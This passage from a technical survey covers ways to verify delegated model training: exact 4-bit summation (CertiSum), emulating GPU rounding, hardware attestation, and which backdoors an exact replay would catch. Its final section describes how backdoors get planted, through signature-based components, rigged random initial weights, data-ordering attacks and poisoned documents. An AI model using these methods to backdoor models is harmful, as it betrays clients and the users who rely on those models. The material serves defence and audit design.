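Integer addition is exact as long as the total doesn't overflow, and GPUs do it quickly. Open-1B relied on this for its 8-bit layers. *Agatha* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had already combined integer arithmetic with fixed-order floating-point sums to settle disputes about inference on Ethereum. Each of its basic operations either works on integers or follows the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic exactly. The paper also reports that PyTorch gave three different results for the same matrix multiplication when it ran on 4, 8 and 12 virtual cores of the same type of processor.

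Agatha narrows a dispute one level further than Verde. The parties first find the disputed operator, then a single basic operation inside it, such as an addition or multiplication. A smart contract repeats only that operation, using integer instructions to emulate floating-point arithmetic. A dispute that reaches this final step costs about as much as 86 simple payments. On CPUs, Agatha's consistency rules slowed three image-recognition networks by 3.0 percent on average. Zheng and colleagues left training to future work.

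A trainer could avoid floating point by converting the whole run to fixed point, but training involves numbers of very different sizes. A 32-bit format with 16 bits after the binary point covers values up to about 32,768 in steps of 0.000015, so a gradient of 0.000001 becomes zero. Multiplying all gradients by a million before storing them would preserve the small ones, but any gradient above about 0.03 would overflow.

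For inference, a developer can measure the range of each layer's values in advance and choose a scale to suit it. During training, the weights and gradients keep changing, so a scale that suits the early steps may not suit the later ones. One early attempt at Open-1B failed for a similar reason.

### How CertiSum checks a sum

Rhyner and colleagues found a way to get exact sums in 4-bit training with less computation. With such small inputs, the GPU's ordinary 32-bit addition often makes no rounding errors. Their method, CertiSum, lets the GPU multiply the matrices as usual, checks which results are certain to be exact, and recomputes the rest.

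An MXFP4 number has a sign and a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, multiplied by a power-of-two scale shared across its block. In units of half the scale, the magnitudes are the integers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, so the product of any two is an integer no larger than 144.

A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every integer up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. The GPU therefore adds the products exactly if no running total goes beyond this limit. Since the order of addition is unknown, CertiSum checks a condition that covers all orders:

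|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ| < 2²⁴.

Here aₖ and bₖ are the integers in the two rows being multiplied. No running total, in any order of addition, exceeds this sum of absolute values in magnitude. Checking only the final total would not be enough. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a GPU that adds from left to right rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ and returns 0.

Take a sum of 4,096 products, which is a typical length in a language model:

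- If all the blocks in each row have the same scale, the worst case is 4,096 × 144 = 589,824. This is less than 4 percent of the limit, so the sum is exact whatever the values are.
- If the scales in one row differ by up to a factor of 32, the common unit has to suit the smallest scale, and a number in a block with the largest scale can be as large as 12 × 32 = 384. The bound is now 4,096 × 384 × 12 = 18,874,368, which exceeds the limit.

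A sum that fails this worst-case calculation may still be exact, because most numbers are smaller than the maximum. CertiSum therefore runs up to three checks on the actual values, each requiring more computation than the last.

The first check needs only a few statistics about each row, such as its largest absolute value and the sum of its absolute values. CertiSum collects these while it converts the numbers to 4 bits. In the second case above, the absolute values in the row with uneven scales can add up to at most 1,572,864. If they add up to 1,200,000, multiplying by the other row's maximum of 12 gives 14.4 million, and the sum passes the check. Computing these statistics takes little work because many results share them. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices produces almost 17 million results, but CertiSum summarizes only 8,192 rows and columns.

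If the first check fails, CertiSum can apply the same test to each block of 32 numbers and add up the bounds. The last check multiplies the matrices again with all minus signs removed, which gives the sum of absolute values itself, apart from a small allowance for rounding.

CertiSum recomputes any result that still fails. It can split the sum into pieces short enough to pass, add in 64 bits if the total is certain to fit, or use a large integer made of eighteen 32-bit parts. All three methods return the same bits, so it doesn't matter if two machines use different ones.

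In a 200-step training run on web text, 24 bits were enough for at least 99.2 percent of the matrix multiplication results that Rhyner and colleagues examined. Some types of multiplication rarely pass the checks, so CertiSum skips the checks for attention and for nearly all multiplications that produce weight gradients, and computes these exactly from the start. These exact computations make up 46 to 68 percent of the matrix arithmetic in a training step.

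CertiSum keeps each GPU's partial sums exact until it has merged them all, because rounding them earlier could make the result depend on how the numbers were divided among the GPUs. It also assigns numbers to blocks by their position in the full array, so that they keep the same scales in every layout. In attention, which ends with a division, it computes the numerator and denominator exactly and rounds only the quotient.

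### What Rhyner and colleagues tested

The 200-step comparison of AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200 described earlier included runs of Qwen3-8B-Base with CertiSum. In these runs, the losses were identical at every step, as were the final weights and optimizer states. This held for both web text and source code, and with either one or four GPUs.

Rhyner and colleagues also used CertiSum in their test on AMD hardware, where they changed the layout every 40 steps. The layouts split the batch, each text or the matrix multiplications across two or four GPUs, and every loss matched that of an uninterrupted run on one GPU.

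In tests on AMD GPUs with three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, CertiSum added 11.8 to 60.5 percent to the time per step with larger inputs and 15.4 to 77.3 percent with smaller ones, compared with a version of the same software without exact sums. A job that takes ten hours in ordinary 4-bit arithmetic would take about 11 to 16 hours with the larger inputs.

CertiSum's running time also depends on the data. When Rhyner and colleagues switched from web text to source code, its steps took 16 to 22 percent longer, mostly because of the extra checking and exact computation. The baseline's time changed by less than 0.5 percent.

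CertiSum was never slower than the 16-bit training that most clients would otherwise choose, and with larger inputs it was up to 1.24 times as fast. Open-1B's reproducible software took more than five times as long as 16-bit PyTorch. The two figures come from different models and GPUs. Much of CertiSum's advantage comes from the speed of 4-bit matrix units, so a client gets that advantage only if it accepts 4-bit training on recent hardware.

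CertiSum also leaves a dishonest trainer less freedom than a tolerance or a rounding log does. Each sum has only one correct result, so the trainer can't choose among several that would all pass.

The tests were short and used at most four GPUs. Each cross-vendor run processed about 820,000 tokens, fewer than Open-1B processed in a single step. In the cross-vendor test with four GPUs, each GPU computed complete sums, so nobody has yet shown that AMD and NVIDIA machines agree when they divide individual sums among GPUs.

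Rhyner and colleagues prove that the results match if certain conditions hold, so short runs are less of a concern here than for a method that relies on measured differences. A longer run or a different chip could still violate those conditions. One condition is that the matrix unit returns the exact total whenever a 32-bit number can represent it. Some units drop low-order bits too early to do this, and Rhyner and colleagues say each new platform needs testing.

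The rest of the training step also has to match. Rhyner and colleagues used the same lookup tables on both platforms for two functions and wrote a correctly rounded exponential for the loss, with the CPU handling difficult cases. Other sums, such as the one for the gradient's overall size, need either exact addition or a fixed order.

The method should also work for other formats with small blocks, but 8-bit numbers have more digits, so fewer sums would pass the checks and more would have to be computed exactly.

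### Inferring the rules of a matrix unit

RepOps and CertiSum both require the trainer to use special software. The alternative is to let the trainer use the GPU's normal arithmetic and have the other party imitate it, including its rounding errors. This is hard because manufacturers don't publish how their matrix units round, so researchers have to work it out by feeding in chosen numbers and examining the output.

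Badash and colleagues did this for *Hawkeye*, which reproduces the results of NVIDIA's matrix units on a CPU. One of their tests finds out how many digits the unit keeps. It computes

1 − 1 + 2⁻ᶜ

for larger and larger c. The correct answer is always 2⁻ᶜ, but the unit drops any bits that are too far below the largest term. On an A100, 2⁻²⁴ survives and 2⁻²⁵ disappears. If the small term is 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵, the unit returns 2⁻²⁴, so it cuts off the extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

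Another test determines which products the unit adds together. It fills part of the sum with large numbers that cancel, then repeats the calculation with zeros in their place. If the two results are identical, the large numbers must have cancelled before the unit added anything else. Badash and colleagues used this test to find that an A100 adds the running total and the first eight products, then adds the other eight to the result. An H100 adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more bit.

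The A100's adder is described as 24 bits wide (Badash and colleagues), 25 bits (studies cited in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026)) or 26 bits (Cankaya). These descriptions probably refer to the same circuit but count its bits differently. If 2⁻²⁴ is kept when added to 1, the unit has 24 bits after the binary point. It needs another bit for the 1, and one more because the product of two numbers below 2 can be almost 4.

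Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) covered many more chips in *MMA-Sim*. They tested the order of addition with inputs containing a very large number X, its negative, and several copies of a tiny number y. Suppose the input is X, y, −X, y, y. A unit that adds from left to right loses the first y when it adds it to X, but keeps the two after −X and returns 2y. A unit that adds all five at once loses every y and returns 0. They reconstructed the full order for each instruction by changing the positions of X and −X. They then wrote a simulator in Python and corrected it until it matched the hardware on more than a million sets of random inputs per instruction.

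Describing ten generations of GPUs required nine different algorithms. AMD's CDNA2 chips replace subnormal numbers with zero in 16-bit multiplication, which earlier work had linked to worse training results. NVIDIA's Hopper and Ada Lovelace chips keep fewer digits than usual when they add products of 8-bit numbers, so an 8-bit version of CertiSum could not assume that ordinary sums below 2²⁴ are exact on those chips.

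*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) describes a similar process of designing tests, building a model and comparing it with the hardware on random inputs. The resulting models run in MATLAB. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* adds models for five AMD GPUs, from the MI100 to the MI300X.

### Inferring what the library does

A matrix unit adds only a few products at a time, and the kernel combines the results, so a simulator must also reproduce the kernel's order of addition.

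In *Hawkeye*, Badash and colleagues report that an A100 returned 0.0020 for 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001, while an L40S, an Ada Lovelace GPU, returned 0. But they also found that the matrix units in these two generations have the same structure, and by their rules an A100 that adds the four products together should also return 0. The A100 may have used a kernel that arranged the products differently, and a model of the matrix unit alone would not reproduce that arrangement.

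To work out the order of addition in cuBLAS, Yang and colleagues place a tiny number r at the start of an otherwise empty sum, and a large number L and its negative next to each other further along. In one test, the sum had 576 positions, numbered from 0, with r at position 0:

- With L anywhere from position 1 to 191, the output was 0. L was in the same part of the sum as r and absorbed it.
- From position 192, the output was r. L and −L were now in a later part and cancelled there.
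- At position 383, the output was 0 again. L was at the end of one part and −L at the start of the next, so they did not cancel before the library combined the parts.

The library had therefore split the sum into three parts of 192. Yang and colleagues repeated such tests for every kind of kernel that cuBLAS could choose, and wrote their own versions. On a GB300, their versions gave the same bits as cuBLAS for all but 60 of 110,813 random matrix shapes. The 60 exceptions come from the cuBLAS bug that leaves out the end of some very long sums.

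The rewritten kernels still use the GPU's matrix units, which keeps them fast, at 56 to 93 percent of cuBLAS's speed for larger multiplications. However, they match a trainer's results bit for bit only on a GPU whose matrix units round in the same way. Reproducing those results on a CPU would require both the kernel's order of operations and a model of the matrix unit's arithmetic.

| Work | Hardware | Number formats | What runs the replay |
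|---|---|---|---|
| Badash and colleagues | NVIDIA Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace | 8-bit and 16-bit | A CPU |
| Xie and colleagues | Eight NVIDIA generations, AMD CDNA2 and CDNA3 | All floating-point formats of the matrix units | A Python simulator |
| *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* | NVIDIA V100, A100, H100 and B200 | 8-bit, 16-bit and 19-bit | MATLAB models |
| Yang and colleagues | NVIDIA H100, GB200 and GB300 | 8-bit and 16-bit | The same type of GPU |

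All this work concerns matrix multiplication. Badash and colleagues leave attention, convolutions and integrating their simulator into a real model to future work. Nobody appears to have used any of these models of GPU arithmetic to replay a training step.

### Fast enough for a referee

Badash and colleagues found that *Hawkeye* took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor, depending on the number format and the GPU it emulated. They argue that a slow replay is tolerable because an auditor only has to run it once.

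That is true for one multiplication but not for a training run. A full-size Open-1B step involves about as much arithmetic as 330,000 such multiplications. If each takes 48 seconds, the processor would need about six months for one step and about 40,000 years for the whole run. Badash and colleagues suggest a GPU version, which would be faster but would still have to replace each operation of a matrix unit with many ordinary instructions.

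A referee in a protocol like Verde needs to repeat only one operator, so a running time of less than a minute is acceptable. If the parties narrow the dispute to a single entry of the output matrix, the referee has to add only 4,096 products.

Emulation would shift the extra computation needed for reproducibility from the trainers to the referee. With RepOps, both trainers run slower software for the entire job so that a referee with any kind of computer can check the result. Emulation would let the trainers use ordinary deterministic software, which is much faster, and the referee would do extra work only in a dispute. The referee would not need a GPU, and could still settle the dispute after the type of GPU used for training had gone out of use.

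However, the two trainers would have to use GPUs that give identical results, along with the same software and layout. Emulation does not make an AMD trainer agree with an NVIDIA trainer, since one of them would have to emulate the other's GPUs for the whole run. If the trainers' type of GPU is still available, a client may find it simpler to rent one for a few minutes and repeat the disputed operator on it. Emulation is more useful when the client doesn't trust rented hardware or when the referee is a smart contract.

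The referee also needs exact models of the operators that do not use matrix units. Badash and colleagues point to a library that reproduces, on a CPU, NVIDIA's versions of functions such as exponentials. Attention kernels combine such functions with matrix multiplication, so a referee would also need to know the order of operations in those kernels.

Random tests can miss rare errors in the simulator, and a dishonest trainer could exploit one. Suppose honest training reaches an operator whose input makes the simulator return the wrong bits. A dishonest trainer that knows about the error could submit the simulator's output for that operator and poison the data in a later step. The two trainers' results would first differ at that operator, so the referee would reject the honest trainer and never examine the poisoned step. The client could guard against this by repeating the disputed operator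 on a real GPU of the trainers' type before accepting the verdict.

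## Hardware attestation instead of re-execution

The methods described so far check a training run by repeating at least part of it. With hardware attestation, the trainer runs the job on chips that produce a signed report of which program they are running. The client checks this report, so nobody has to repeat any of the training.

### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer. The hardware prevents everything outside it, including the operating system and the machine's administrators, from reading or changing the programs and data inside. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way, and it is then called a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA GPUs have offered similar protection since the H100.

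Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check that such an environment is genuine and find out which software it is running. For a job on NVIDIA GPUs, it works roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA puts a private signing key into each GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. The CPU has secret keys of its own.
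2. When the virtual machine starts, the CPU hashes the software loaded into it. This hash is the measurement. The GPU measures its firmware and settings, and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The client sends a random number, which the machine has to include in its report so that the trainer cannot reuse an old one. The CPU and GPU each supply signed evidence of their measurements.
4. The client checks that the signatures come from genuine chips and compares the measurements with the values it expects. The manufacturers provide these values for their own firmware, and the client can calculate the value for its training software.
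5. If everything matches, the client sends the virtual machine the key that decrypts its data.

The trainer can therefore run the job without ever seeing the dataset.

### Attesting a training run

These steps show which software the virtual machine started with. The client also needs to know which data went in and which weights came out.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that adds this information. Inside the confidential virtual machine, the measured program hashes the dataset, the model architecture, the training settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It then trains the model and hashes the final weights. For fine-tuning, it also hashes the starting weights. The signed report covers all these hashes and the GPU's own evidence.

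The client compares the reported dataset hash with the hash of its own copy, and the output hash with the hash of the weights it received. The first comparison fails if the trainer added poisoned examples to the dataset, and the second fails if it edited the weights after training.

Large datasets complicate this because they often stay on an ordinary disk outside the protected area. The machine's owner could supply the clean data for hashing and swap in poisoned data for training. PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record dᵢ together with its position i at the moment the program reads it, then multiplying the results:

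h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n).

Here h turns each record into an element of a large finite field. The product of these elements is the same in any order, so the client can calculate the expected value without knowing how the program shuffled the data. If the disk returns record 7 when the program requested record 12, the product changes.

Hashing every record slows a program considerably when it does little other computation. Calculating statistics for BookCorpus, a large collection of books, took 577 minutes with per-record hashing and 332 minutes without it. When the dataset fitted into protected memory, the program could hash it once, which added only seconds. Training does far more computation per record, so hashing adds proportionally less time. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11 percent for common operations. Their baseline already ran in a confidential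 virtual machine, so this figure excludes the overhead of that protection.

The prototype used an Intel processor and one H100. It trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and used LoRA to fine-tune three larger models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. An earlier system, *Laminator* (2024), also attested training, but it had to run all the computation inside a protected area of the CPU, which is impractical for large language models.

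A run on several GPUs needs an attestation report from every one of them, since a single compromised GPU could send false gradients to the others. The links between them also need protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that on machines with eight Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, attestation covers the GPUs and the switches that connect them. However, traffic on these machines over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, is unencrypted. NVIDIA says it removed the encryption to improve performance. Newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

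Larger runs need several confidential virtual machines that check one another's reports before they exchange gradients. Open-1B, for example, would have needed six, one for each machine. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how a model was developed, leaves attestation across several training machines to future work.

### Why nondeterminism does not matter

Attestation avoids mismatched bits because there is only one run. The report covers whatever weights result, even if the GPU adds numbers in an unusual order. The client still compares hashes, but of two copies of the same file. The trainer can use any supported type of GPU and the fastest available kernels, without fixing the order of operations or keeping a rounding log.

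However, two honest runs can produce different weights and both have valid reports. A trainer could therefore repeat the job many times and deliver the version that suits it best, much as it could by choosing rounding directions in a log. The client can make this harder by releasing the decryption key separately for each start of the program and asking for an explanation of every restart.

Attestation also does not check whether the chip calculated correctly. A GPU with silent data corruption can have a genuine key and run the right program, so the faulty weights it produces would pass attestation.

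### What confidential training costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026) report the most relevant measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They trained models with the protection on and off, using one machine with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel host. The table gives the time per training step.

| Model | Protection off | Protection on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
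| 41B parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41B parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43B parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token. The paper summarizes the training overhead as 10 to 13 percent, which leaves out the 8-bit result.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs, since the calculations ran at almost full speed. In a separate test on four GPUs, encryption reduced the bandwidth for adding up values across GPUs from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. That is a 16 percent drop, although the paper reports 10 percent.

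Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine took, and they did not test whether the protection was secure. NVIDIA's claim of up to 98 percent of normal performance applies only to inference.

An earlier paper, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reported far larger slowdowns. Training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. But NVIDIA had not yet released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee, Wang and colleagues imitated its encryption with their own GPU programs. They checked these programs against a real H100, but with only one GPU, so the check did not cover the links between GPUs, where most of the slowdown arose.

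Their explanation of the cost is still useful. In the usual method for summing gradients, the GPUs pass pieces around a ring and encrypt or decrypt them at every stage. With n GPUs and k separate sums per training step, each GPU has to do

4k(n − 1)

encryption or decryption operations. GPT-2 XL needed 142 sums per step, which makes 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Sending fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown from a factor of 41.6 to about 3. The test also used one example per GPU at a time, so there was little computation to hide the communication behind.

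The B200 results are the better guide to current hardware, but they cover only one machine. In a larger cluster, GPUs normally exchange data with the network card directly. Asad and Grunseid explain that the protected mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the CPUs at both ends. A new standard called TDISP is meant to restore the direct route, but their system did not yet support it.

If the 13 percent overhead also applied across machines, a run like Open-1B's would take about 5,300 GPU-hours with ordinary PyTorch and attestation. Two runs with Gensyn's reproducible software would take 64,000 GPU-hours. A client who can accept attestation's assumptions would therefore need much less compute.

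### Physical access and stolen keys

The main difficulty is that the trainer may own the machine. Confidential computing was developed largely for cloud customers who distrust the cloud company's software and staff. A trainer with its own data center can also open the server and tamper with its hardware for as long as it likes.

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys from current confidential-computing hardware, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. NVIDIA's position, as stated by Nertney and Mandakolathur, is that the protected mode covers "basic physical attacks", such as a device that reads traffic between the CPU and GPU, but not "sophisticated physical attacks". Intel and AMD also exclude physical attacks of this kind from the scope of their protections.

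A client can reduce the risk by requiring the trainer to rent machines from a cloud company that has no interest in the model. The trainer would then need help from someone inside the data center to tamper with them. If the trainer insists on using its own machines, the client could pay for inspections and seals, but a signed report does not by itself show where a chip is or who has had access to it.

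Srivastava and colleagues object that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. Anyone who has the key can sign a report for a job that never ran. Extracting a CPU key is at least as dangerous in a design like PAL\*M's, where the CPU's signature covers the hashes of the data and weights.

A client can limit the damage from a stolen key by accepting reports only from chips it registered before the job, because a key stolen from any other machine is then useless. Manufacturers can also revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft, and until then a forged report looks the same as a genuine one.

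### Trusting the manufacturer

The manufacturer creates the keys, signs the firmware and supplies the expected measurements. If it makes a mistake or cooperates with an attacker, the client has no independent way to notice. A protected training job needs an NVIDIA GPU and a processor from Intel or AMD, so a failure by either the GPU manufacturer or the processor manufacturer can invalidate the result.

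Trusting the manufacturer may be acceptable for a commercial client, because the manufacturer has little to gain from sabotaging one customer's model and would lose a great deal of business if anyone found out. Governments that want to verify each other's training have more reason to worry. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that an international agreement can't depend on any single company's supply chain. They estimate that developing and installing special verification chips would take six to ten years.

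### Malicious code and unmeasured inputs

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. If the trainer writes the software and the client approves its hash without reading the source code, the program can add a backdoor to the model and still produce a valid report. The client, or someone it trusts, therefore has to inspect the code and build the virtual machine's software from it to get the expected hash.

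Training scripts often load more files after they start, such as software packages, configuration files and saved checkpoints. The attestation report covers these files only if the measured program hashes them before use. It is safer to include every package in the measured software, block downloads during the run and reject any data file whose hash is not on the client's list.

Even approved code can have security flaws. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) points out that existing systems attest only the environment's initial state, so they miss later attacks inside it. The paper cites known flaws in PyTorch and TensorFlow. An attacker who exploits one could replace the weights after the program has measured them, and the attestation report would not show the change.

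Their system, EVOLVE, tries to detect such changes. A modified compiler adds a check before nearly every write to memory and every jump whose destination the program computes while running. A small monitor runs these checks and records whether anything other than the requested operation altered the output. The signed report includes this record alongside the hashes of the input and output.

With EVOLVE, inference requests on a CPU took 1.07 times as long on average for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network. A training version would also have to cover the much larger training software and the GPU's memory, and its overhead is unknown.

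### Combining attestation with replay

Refereed delegation and attestation fail under different conditions, which makes it useful to combine them.

| | Refereed delegation | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | At least one trainer is honest | The chips, their keys and their manufacturers are trustworthy |
| Full training runs | At least two | One |
| Identical bits needed | Yes | No |
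| Who can read the data | Every trainer | The approved program |
| Defective chip | Causes a mismatch | Can go unnoticed |

An auditor could combine attestation of the whole run with re-execution of a random sample of its steps on a machine that the auditor controls. The attested program would hash its state after every step and include the root of a Merkle tree of these hashes in the attestation report. Re-executing the sample might reveal a forged report or a GPU that often makes errors.

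Suppose the client thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the trainer can forge reports, and the auditor repeats 1 percent of the steps. A trainer that corrupts 250 scattered steps would succeed only if it can forge reports and the sample misses every corrupted step, which has a probability of about 0.16 percent. If the trainer corrupts only one step, the probability is 1.98 percent, compared with 2 percent without sampling.

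Checking the sample again requires the trainer and auditor to produce identical bits. If deterministic settings slow training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent, as in the Llama tests, and the protection adds 13 percent, the run would take about 15 to 22 percent longer than an ordinary one. The auditor may have to turn on the protected mode for its replay too. Asad and Grunseid found that this mode disables one way of sending data to several GPUs at once and makes the usual kernel timing unreliable. A library might therefore choose different kernels, or add numbers in a different order, unless the trainer and auditor fix these choices in advance.

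For stronger protection, the client could hire two trainers, one with attested hardware and one without, and have a referee settle any dispute. The client would get the right result if either the ordinary trainer is honest or the other trainer's attestation is sound. The client would pay for two full runs, so this makes sense mainly for a model where a backdoor would do serious harm.

Attestation can also hide the client's data from the auditor, who usually sees it during replay. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests that a verifier could use a trusted execution environment to run confidential tests on a model's weights. An auditor could similarly repeat training steps inside one and learn only whether the hashes match.

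Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use attestation for a smaller part of their design, the devices that record traffic between machines. Without this record, a trainer could commit to the results of a computation that never took place. The stronger version uses recording devices that the auditor owns and installs, while the weaker one uses attested network cards, which are easier to add to existing clusters but more vulnerable to tampering with their firmware or supply chain. Neither version records the traffic between GPUs inside a machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that trusted execution on the GPUs might fill this gap.

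## Which backdoors an exact replay would expose

Suppose an auditor has replayed every step of a training run, and the final hash matches that of the weights the client received. Changing even one bit of the weights would have changed the hash, so nothing outside the declared run can have put a backdoor in them. But if a backdoor follows from the declared inputs, the auditor's copy will contain it too.

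### Departures from the declared run

The table shows where a replay would first differ from a dishonest trainer's record.

| What the trainer did | First difference | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Added undisclosed examples | The first step that used them | The batch is not the declared one, or the recorded result does not follow from it |
| Changed labels | The first step with a changed label | The same, because the batch includes the labels |
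| Edited the weights between two steps | The step next to the edit | The recorded state does not follow from the previous one |
| Edited the weights after the last step | The delivered weights | Their hash differs from that of the final state |
| Skipped steps | The first missing step | The next recorded state is the result of a different step, or is missing |

A replay can also expose tampering by an outsider. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) points out that malicious code could be in the operating system, the disk, the storage software or the program that selects examples. If this code affects the trainer's machines but not the auditor's, the results will differ even though the trainer is honest.

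Comparing hashes can expose backdoors that no practical test of the model would find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes one that uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a component to a classifier that checks whether the input contains a valid signature. Someone with the secret key can slightly change any input so that it contains one, and the classifier then gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model behaves differently is computationally infeasible. However, the added component changes the model, so its hash would not match that of an honest replay.

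Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, planted a backdoor by altering one layer of trained image classifiers. None of the five defences they tried removed it without making the model unusable, but an auditor with an honest replay would also notice this change immediately. They also argue that trained networks already contain directions an attacker can exploit without planting anything. A replay would not expose those directions, because honest training produces them.

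### Backdoors that a replay reproduces

An exact replay would not expose poisoned examples that were already in the dataset the client approved, because the trainer and the auditor would both train on them. Inspecting the data is a separate and large job. Open-1B's dataset has about 332 million documents, and Donaghy and colleagues mostly relied on filtering done by the publishers of its source collections. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, which would be about one in 1.3 million of Open-1B's documents. Nobody has reported such documents in Open-1B's data.

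**Backdoored starting weights.** A fine-tuning job and its audit begin with the same existing model, and the hash shows only that both used the same file. Training on clean data may not remove a backdoor already in that file. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. A client would notice if fine-tuning had no effect, so an attacker would have to limit this protection to the part that contains the backdoor. To rule out such a backdoor, an auditor would also have to replay the starting model's training from its random initial weights.

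If the agreed training program or one of its libraries inserts a backdoor, it will insert the same one during the replay, so comparing the two runs won't expose it. Only inspecting the code or replaying some steps with independently written software could reveal it.

The trainer may deliver the correct weights for the audit and then serve a different model to the client's users. An exact replay would not expose this because the swap happens after the replay is finished. The client can avoid the problem by running the audited weights on its own machines, or it can use attestation or an inference check such as *TOPLOC*.

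### Choices left to the trainer

A trainer can sometimes plant a backdoor without breaking any declared rule, by exploiting choices that the client left open. Training involves many random choices, and *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) lists the split between training and test data, the selection of batches, the initial weights, random changes to the examples, and dropout. If the trainer makes these choices and the auditor copies them from the trainer's records, the replay will match even if they were not random.

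Two of the three backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues construct depend on how the trainer draws random weights. Both concern small networks with a single hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed while the output layer is trained. The malicious trainer uses the right data and follows the training algorithm, but draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can change the classifier's decision by adding a secret key to the input.

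A trainer can plant a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers used in training. Publishing those numbers with the weights and data would not expose it, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient program can distinguish the manipulated numbers from honest ones. An auditor who reran the training with the trainer's numbers would get identical bits and approve the model.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers, if the first layer is random and never trained and the others meet certain mathematical conditions. The backdoor lets the attacker change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could help someone get past a detector. In an experiment with a single layer, the best changes found by three other algorithms moved the output more than 100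 million times as far as the attacker's secret change did. That experiment used a stronger backdoor than the paper's proof of undetectability covers.

They also report that the secret key in one of the 2022 constructions gives its owner no real advantage, because anyone can efficiently find inputs that fool the model more effectively than those made with the key.

Neither paper shows that such a backdoor would survive in an ordinary language model, where training changes all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a pattern hidden in the initial weights could persist through gradient descent.

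Each training step moves the weights in a direction that depends on its batch, so whoever chooses the order of the data has some control over the model. Shumailov and colleagues used this to plant backdoors with unaltered training images. They looked for sets of these images that would change the weights in nearly the same way as images with a trigger and a false label.

The main test used a network that classifies small photographs. With a trigger pattern spread over the whole image, the attacked model gave the attacker's chosen label to 91 percent of test images with the trigger. A model trained on openly poisoned data did so for over 99 percent, and an unattacked model for about 11 percent. When the attacker had no access to the model during training, the best result was 68 percent. A trigger made of white lines was much less effective, at 34 percent with access and 18 percent without.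 The success rate varied considerably with the chosen label.

In the backdoor experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, some images could appear repeatedly and others not at all, although the paper's title suggests that changing the order was enough. When they used every image exactly once and changed only the order, they lowered the model's accuracy but did not demonstrate a backdoor. On the same photographs, rearranging whole batches reduced accuracy from about 91 percent to 79 percent, and regrouping the images into different batches reduced it to about 30 percent.

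An auditor can check that the trainer used each example the declared number of times. This check would rule out the backdoor attack as tested, although someone may find one that works only by changing the order of the examples. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) mentions only one other known attack that plants backdoors through randomness. That attack manipulates the random changes programs make to training examples.

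### Fixing the seed and the order before training

The remedy is to take these choices away from the trainer. Publishing the order in advance is not enough if the trainer chose it, because the trainer could first run the job in secret, find an order that suits it, publish that order and train again. The choice has to come from a procedure that neither side controls:

1. The client and the trainer agree on the data, code and settings and publish a commitment R to all of them.
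2. Each side picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it.
3. Both reveal their strings, a and b. The seed is H(a ‖ b ‖ R).
4. An agreed generator derives the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice from this seed.

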